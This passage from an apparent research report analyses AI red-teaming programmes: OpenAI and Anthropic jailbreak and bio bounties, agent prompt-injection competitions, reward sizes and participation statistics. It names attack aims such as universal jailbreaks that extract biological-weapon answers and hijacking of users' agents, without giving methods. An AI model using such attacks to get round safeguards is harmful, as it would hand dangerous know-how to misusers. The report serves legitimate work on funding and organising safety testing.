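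The wider law offers testers only partial reassurance. Legal scholars have proposed legislation to protect any security researcher who acts in good faith. The US Department of Justice moved in that direction in 2022 with a new policy on charging people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. But the policy guides prosecutors and doesn't prevent a company from suing. It is also less clear how protection for security research applies to someone who merely gets a chatbot to write something harmful.

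It also does not prevent a company from closing a tester's account. An automated monitor can't easily distinguish a red-teamer asking for weapon instructions from a criminal doing the same. Testers who also use the account for their ordinary work have more to lose. A developer can largely remove this risk by registering testers' accounts and exempting them from automatic suspension, as long as staff still watch for abuse.

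### Whether pay displaces enjoyment

If many testers search for fun, paying them might turn a pastime into work and reduce their interest. The interviews provide a little support for this. One bug hunter said bounties were enjoyable only as a hobby and would lose their appeal as a full-time job. Fourteen valued choosing their own hours, which a contract with deadlines would take away.

Other testers described money and enjoyment as working together. One compared bug hunting to gambling and said not knowing when the next payout would come was part of the fun. Respondents to the larger survey rated money, learning and enjoyment as the three greatest benefits. Four interviewees said they would report a bug whether or not anyone paid them, so rewards had evidently not removed their other motives.

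Testers' behaviour also gives no sign that pay displaces other motives on a large scale. Google's testers did not lose interest when it roughly tripled its top rewards. But they were already working in a paid programme, and displacement seems most likely when an organiser starts paying people who used to search for free.

Whether someone keeps testing could then depend on the size of the prize. Suppose an evening of testing costs someone $150 in time but gives them $200 worth of enjoyment, so they search unpaid. Suppose also that payment would remove all the enjoyment. With a 2% chance of finding the flaw and no rivals, a $5,000 prize would be worth $100 to them, less than their time, so they would stop. A $10,000 prize would be worth $200, so they would continue. If payment reduced enjoyment this much, a small bounty would discourage such people from testing, though it might still attract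 others.

Interviews can't establish whether payment reduces testers' own interest in the work, because testers may not know how they would have felt without the money. An organiser could test this by offering payment to a random half of its volunteers for a few weeks, then withdrawing it and comparing how much each half searches for flaws afterwards. If the half offered payment searches less, the money probably displaced some of their interest.

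## What AI companies' own programmes show

AI companies usually publish what they will pay for a flaw, but they rarely say how many people searched or what those people found. Their programmes still show how they have divided spending between rewards and recruitment, and organisers of several open competitions have released participation figures.

### OpenAI's security bounty

OpenAI's security bounty, which pays for conventional flaws in its products and infrastructure, opened in April 2023. By mid-June, over 4,500 researchers had signed up, according to The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*. OpenAI had accepted 50 flaws and paid about $786 for each on average, or $39,300 in all. By late March 2026 it had rewarded 409 flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. The programme rewarded about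 25 flaws a month at first and 11 a month afterwards. Software bounties show a similar decline as they age.

In March 2025, OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* announced that the company's top reward for exceptional findings would rise from $20,000 to $100,000. A year later, the average payment over three months was $590.95, according to Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. That was less than the 2023 average. At 11 flaws a month, OpenAI would have paid about $19,500 in those three months, a fifth of one top reward. The higher maximum did little for the typical successful tester, who was finding ordinary flaws.

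On November 2, 2026, OpenAI raised its bug bounty rewards but kept the $100,000 limit for exceptional findings. The midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. A critical flaw in a core product can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses.

Three bonuses multiply the base reward. A reproducible demonstration adds 15%, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*, and a flaw in a recently launched feature can add 30%, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità*. The third is a loyalty bonus with five tiers. OpenAI's largest example comes to $171,925, which implies a 15% loyalty bonus.

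In the company's other example, the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577. The new reward matches a $30,000 base with the same three bonuses. A newcomer who found an equally serious flaw in an older feature and demonstrated it well would earn $34,500, still more than five times the old reward.

The bonus for good demonstrations reduces triage, and the bonus for new features directs researchers to where they are most likely to find something. The loyalty bonus is meant to keep veterans searching, but it may be too small to do so alone. In the HackerOne data described earlier, a researcher's expected payoff at the tenth finding was about 35% of its value at the first, and an extra 15% would raise that only to 40%.

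The new rewards could be an expensive way to get ordinary flaws. If OpenAI's average payment quadrupled and its testers had an elasticity of 0.2, the top of the range estimated for HackerOne, it would receive about 32% more flaws and pay about $7,900 for each extra flaw. The increase is easier to justify if it brings in serious flaws, because reports of serious flaws responded much more strongly when Google raised its rewards in 2024.

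Critics had already called OpenAI's rewards low. In October 2026 it paid the security company Parameter $5,000 for reporting a flaw that exposed users' private conversations, and the developer Simon Willison thought this might be too little, according to Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026). Punto Informatico also describes the old rewards as rather low compared with competitors'.

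Parameter may still receive more, because OpenAI promised to pay the difference on bounties it had awarded in the 30 days before the announcement, and Parameter reported its flaw only 15 days before. Another advantage of backdating is that testers who expect a rise gain less by delaying their reports.

OpenAI also announced a contract with a security firm, Cathedral Systems, whose researchers will work alongside OpenAI's staff and use its models to look for weaknesses. The company's reason was that "traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient" (quoted in the TechRadar article of that title). OpenAI was therefore hiring experts and raising rewards at the same time. In the search models, hiring experts discourages outside testers, so some of the new reward money may go towards keeping testers who would otherwise have left.

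### The public safety bounty and its critics

In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a second public bounty, for safety problems and abuse that may not count as security flaws. It covers AI agents that take harmful actions, leaks of the company's proprietary information and ways around its controls on accounts. According to Quinn, the top reward is $7,500, and OpenAI paid an average of $500 for two reports in the first few days.

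*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, the forum post mentioned earlier, puts the total at six reports by the middle of 2026 and the average reward over the previous three months at $250, the lowest on offer. If the other four reports earned $250 each, OpenAI had paid about $2,000 in all.

The post lists three possible explanations and calls the first the most likely: OpenAI's systems may already be robust, too few people may be looking, or the company may be reading its rules narrowly to save money. The figures can't show which is right, because they don't include the number of people who searched or the number of reports OpenAI rejected. The post dates the programme to July 2025, but OpenAI announced the public version in March 2026, so the six rewards probably represent a few months of searching, not a year.

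He also complains that the scope is too narrow. OpenAI's public bounty and Google's AI bounty both exclude jailbreaks. Google pays up to $20,000 for problems such as an AI system leaking a user's private data, with rewards based on the type of flaw and the importance of the product. He argues that both companies should at least pay for jailbreaks that produce dangerous information.

OpenAI has given much the same reason for its limits since 2023, when it wrote that problems with models "do not fit well within a bug bounty program" because nobody can fix them one at a time. In 2026 it added, "we cannot reward requests for general product improvements" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*).

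Disputes are another reason to keep the scope narrow. AI Village, a group that organises AI events at the DEF CON hacker conference, points out that bounty organisers have to justify each refusal to pay, whereas competition organisers can stop once they have awarded the prizes. The platform Bugcrowd may pay a tester from a special fund if a company wrongly refuses to, and may remove a company that causes too many such payments. If a company runs its own bounty and denies that something is a flaw, the tester can publish it at once.

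AI Village thought Google and Microsoft were right to exclude bias from their AI bounties. To show that a model is biased, an outsider needs a carefully built set of tests, and a small mistake can make the result meaningless. This argument is weaker for dangerous jailbreaks, because a company can list a few questions its model must never answer and then check whether the model answers them.

The third complaint concerns reproducibility. OpenAI's announcement requires attacks that hijack a user's AI agent to work at least half the time. According to the forum post, the detailed rules also allow less reliable attacks if their impact is high and the tester can show that they didn't succeed by chance.

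An attack that works one time in twenty has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts, so a persistent attacker could use it. But a reviewer would have to run it 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it work once, compared with five times for an attack that works half the time. A script can do much of this checking cheaply. When an unreliable attack could cause grave harm, paying a smaller bounty for it is probably better than rejecting it.

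OpenAI handles some dangerous jailbreaks through private bounties, which partly answers the criticism about scope. But someone with no red-teaming record who happens to find a way to get dangerous information can't count on a reward from the public bounty and may not qualify for a private one.

### Invited tests on dangerous subjects

OpenAI's private bounties test whether its safeguards prevent biological misuse. Its *Bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025), which opened a few weeks apart, both offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got a model to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. The first team to get all ten answers with several jailbreaks would earn $10,000. In April 2026 OpenAI again offered $25,000, but for answers to only five questions, which should make success easier if the safeguards are equally strong. Each time, it invited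 vetted testers, considered applications from others and required testers to keep everything they found secret.

On July 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent. The programme accepts applications at any time, and applicants from the previous round don't have to reapply. The announcement doesn't give the number of testers, payouts or successful jailbreaks. It also omits the earlier condition that only the first success earns the full reward. If OpenAI now pays for every success, its payouts could keep rising as more testers join.

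How much the doubling helps depends on how well the old prize covered the cost of searching. In the Crowdsearch model, if a lone searcher's expected winnings were 1.25 times the lowest search cost, doubling the prize would raise an unlimited crowd's chance of finding the jailbreak from 37% to 89%. If the expected winnings were already four times that cost, doubling the prize would raise the chance only from 98% to almost 100%, so most of the extra money would be wasted.

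Anthropic has also raised its rewards. According to the forum post, it offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in August 2024 and up to $25,000 in a roughly week-long programme in May 2025. By 2026 the maximum was $35,000. The 2026 programme tests Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen what users ask and what the model writes. Testers need relevant experience and must sign a confidentiality agreement.

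Anthropic has also tried a more open method. In May 2025 it published a question about biological weapons and a form through which anyone could submit a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer it. Anthropic promised to contact anyone who succeeded within seven days, but did not explicitly promise to pay them.

Both companies have raised the prize while still choosing who can compete for it. Their safeguards may also have become harder to beat, which alone would justify a higher prize. But recruiting more testers for dangerous subjects is risky either way, because each one could misuse or leak what they find.

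Rethink Priorities estimated the cost of inviting about 20 trusted testers to examine a company's private systems for a week. It allowed about $200,000 for prizes, $3,000 per tester for travel, accommodation and other expenses, and four months of staff time for recruitment and background checks, or about four working days per tester. For an open contest judged by the developer, Rethink Priorities estimated only $50,000 in prizes and two weeks of work on publicity and submissions.

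Such costs can make raising the prize a better choice than recruiting more testers. In the earlier example with a $25,000 prize, a find rate of 1/2 and ten invitees, each of the next 90 people was worth at most $145 to the organiser, which is less than any serious background check costs.

A universal jailbreak may be much harder to find, which makes extra testers more valuable. In the earlier example with a find rate of 5% and a single prize of $250,000, doubling the prize for ten invitees raises the probability of discovery from 11% to 27%. Inviting 25 more people at the old prize also raises it to 27%, with an expected payout about $67,500 lower. Recruiting is therefore cheaper only if each extra tester costs less than about $2,700. The in-person programme above would exceed that limit on expenses alone, but a remote programme with a short application form might not.

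OpenAI's permanent programme needs less vetting because it goes back to people it has already assessed. But the pool is still small, because few people know both how to get around a model's safeguards and how to judge whether its biological advice is dangerous. Once an organiser has contacted most of them, more outreach will mainly bring in applicants it has to reject.

Less dangerous subjects don't have this problem. Kennedy and colleagues describe a challenge in Singapore that looked for cultural bias in nine languages and countries. Organisers can recruit widely for such work, and they need to because a small group of experts would not know all the languages.

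When the number of testers must be small, the other way to spend money is to hire them on contract. A developer can then set their hours, supervise what they do with dangerous material and compensate them for giving up public credit. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, paying invited experts for their time. Rethink Priorities estimated that OpenAI put between 10 and 100 times as much time into external red-teaming and auditing of GPT-4 as into its public ChatGPT Feedback Contest. That contest was unusually small, so the ratio is not a guide to what a developer should spend.

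The short, fixed list of questions in these private bounties also helps with recruitment. Organisers of other AI prizes told Rethink Priorities that precise criteria attract skilled people, who can tell before they start what would count as success. But a fixed list gives testers no reason to look for dangers it doesn't cover.

### Open competitions

In August 2025 OpenAI ran a much more open test, with $500,000 in prizes, on the competition website Kaggle. Testers attacked gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download. It runs on many laptops, according to Infosecurity Magazine, so testers needed neither an OpenAI account nor permission to attack it. OpenAI asked for vulnerabilities that nobody had identified before (Weedon, 2025, *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*).

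In OpenAI's red-teaming challenge, teams of up to five people had 21 days to submit one entry, and ten teams would each win $50,000, according to Turkmenportal's *OpenAI announced 500 000 USD vulnerability search competition* (2025). Ten equal prizes suit an organiser who wants several good reports more than a single outstanding one. The limit of one entry kept triage manageable and encouraged teams to work out one idea fully. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), from a research institute with a team near the top, reports over 5,900 participants and over 600 in the ranking.

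The DEF CON exercises have moved from competitions towards bounties. In the second exercise, the organisers asked people to find flaws that a model's documentation had missed, not just individual jailbreaks. The winner of the prize for the best single submission describes this in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. AI Village calls the exercise the first of its kind to pay bounties for finding bias. Earlier efforts, including Twitter's in 2021, were competitions, so they avoided the disputes over refusals described above.

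Two large competitions on AI agents ran on a platform owned by the company Gray Swan. In a challenge with the UK government's AI Security Institute, the top five people each succeeded against 924 targets, so they were ranked by speed. They had presumably broken every target. If so, four of the five broke nothing that the fifth had not, although their different methods could still help a developer build defences.

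The top ten together earned about $53,700. Only $10,000 of that was for their places on the main leaderboard, and the rest came from the organiser's other prizes. An organiser can use such prizes to direct testers to particular models or tasks without increasing the overall prize.

The second competition, the prompt injection one described at the start, tested 13 models from nine companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, the organisers' account, reports that they hid the models' names, so participants couldn't choose targets by reputation. Shared competitions also divide the cost of recruitment, because nine developers running separate programmes would each have to find and register many of the same people.

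Two smaller contests provide clearer figures on participation. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day event run by HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box, in which 217 of 504 registrants were active. About 98% of the active participants solved the introductory task, but only 34% solved the last one. In the month-long contest covered by Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026), 295 of the 1,219 people who joined were active.

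### The programmes side by side

The table brings these programmes together. A dash means the accounts named above don't give that figure. None of the accounts gives the hours people spent searching, so the table shows how long each programme ran instead.

| Programme | Who may enter | Signed up | Active | Length | Prize | Paid | Valid findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty, to June 2023 | Anyone | Over 4,500 | – | 2 months | Up to $20,000 | About $39,300 | 50 |
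| OpenAI security bounty, to March 2026 | Anyone | – | – | 3 years | Up to $100,000 | – | 409 |
| OpenAI safety bounty, to mid-2026 | Anyone | – | – | A few months | Up to $7,500 | Perhaps $2,000 | 6 |
| OpenAI biology bounties | Invited people and successful applicants | – | – | Permanent since July 2026 | $25,000, then $50,000 | – | – |
| Anthropic jailbreak bounties | Invited people and successful applicants (2026) | – | – | About a week in May 2025 | Up to $15,000, $25,000, then $35,000 | – | – |
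| Google AI bounty | Anyone | – | – | Permanent | Up to $20,000 | – | – |
| ChatGPT Feedback Contest | Anyone | – | 1,500 entries | – | $10,000 in credits | $10,000 in credits | 20 winning entries |
| Kaggle challenge | Teams of up to five | Over 5,900 | Over 600 in the ranking | 21 days | $500,000 pool | – | 10 prizes on offer |
| Second DEF CON exercise | People at the conference | – | – | – | – | – | – |
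| Agent challenge with the UK institute | Anyone who registered | – | – | – | – | $53,700 to the top ten | 8,955 by the top ten |
| Prompt-injection competition | Anyone who registered | – | 464 | 2 weeks | – | – | 8,648 |
| HackerOne and Hack The Box | Anyone who registered | 504 | 217 | 10 days | – | – | – |
| Zindi challenge | Anyone who registered | 1,219 | 295 | 1 month | $5,000 | – | 42,329 submitted, valid number not given |

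The private bounties test for the most serious harms, but the table has no figures for their participants, payouts or findings. So if nobody wins OpenAI's $50,000 reward, outsiders can't tell whether its safeguards are strong or whether few people tested them.

Where the organisers have released enough figures, it is possible to compare costs and participation.

| Programme | Prize money per sign-up | Share of sign-ups who took part | Prize money per result |
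|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty, to June 2023 | $9 | – | $786 per accepted flaw |
| OpenAI safety bounty | – | – | $250 to $500 per accepted report |
| ChatGPT Feedback Contest | – | – | $7 per entry, or $500 per winning entry |
| Kaggle challenge | $85 | 10% to 51% | $50,000 per winning entry |
| Agent challenge, top ten only | – | – | $6 per successful attack |
| HackerOne and Hack The Box | – | 43% | – |
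| Zindi challenge | $4 | 24% | 12 cents per submitted attack |

The range for Kaggle is wide because participants could enter alone or in teams. About 10% of participants submitted something if each ranked entry came from one person, and about half did if each came from a team of five.

None of these shares measures how many invited people take part. People who register have already shown some interest, whereas an organiser who writes to a list of experts will also reach people who have none, so the share of invited people who search could be lower. It could also be higher in a private bounty with a large prize, where people took the trouble to apply.

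The costs per result range from 12 cents to $50,000, but they don't show which programme was more efficient, because each programme counts something different as a result. In the agent challenge, a result is one successful attack on one target. One of the leading Kaggle entries was a study of weaknesses common to a whole type of safeguard, according to MCML. An accepted flaw in the security bounty is a distinct fault that OpenAI can repair. Zindi's figure includes failed attacks.

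The amounts also leave out most of what an organiser spends, including staff time, platform fees, free model access and triage. Triage probably costs more than the prizes when about 300 people submit over 42,000 attacks for a share of $5,000. Any cost per finding also excludes participants' unpaid work, although a team that spent three weeks on the Kaggle challenge and won nothing still contributed to the result.

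The programmes also tested different models. A model that resists attack well produces few findings, so its programme looks expensive even if the testers were excellent. A developer could compare programmes more fairly by running two on the same model at the same time, with the same definition of a valid finding and a full record of staff costs.

### What the estimate of $50 per participant covers

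Rethink Priorities estimates that bounties attract one participant per $50 of prize money. It divided the total that companies paid through HackerOne in a year by the number of accounts registered there, so the estimate doesn't come from AI programmes. In 2021, companies paid about $57 million and there were about a million accounts, or $57 per account. The 2018 figure was $142.

The number of registered accounts is a poor measure of participation. Many belong to people who signed up in earlier years and may never have looked for bugs, and fewer than 1% of all accounts had ever earned a prize. Dividing the 2021 payments among those prize-winning accounts, of which there were at most 10,000, gives an average of at least $5,700 each.

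The total number of accounts also includes people who joined because of earlier years' prizes. Dividing each year's payments by the accounts added that year gives $142 for 2019, $133 for 2020 and $143 for 2021. These amounts are stable and nearly three times the original estimate. They don't show that another $140 in prizes would attract another person, because publicity and the growing number of companies using HackerOne also attracted people.

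The AI programmes in the table paid or offered between $4 and $85 per sign-up. The Kaggle prize was a hundred times as large as the Zindi prize but attracted only about five times as many people. OpenAI's reputation and Kaggle's large membership probably explain part of that difference, so the effect of the money alone could be smaller.

At the participation rates in the two smaller contests, $50 per sign-up would work out to $115 to $210 per active searcher. A designer could use that range as a first guess for an open competition on a harmless subject, then replace it with figures from a pilot. The range would be far too low for a private biology bounty, where the organiser may have to spend several days checking each person before that person can begin.
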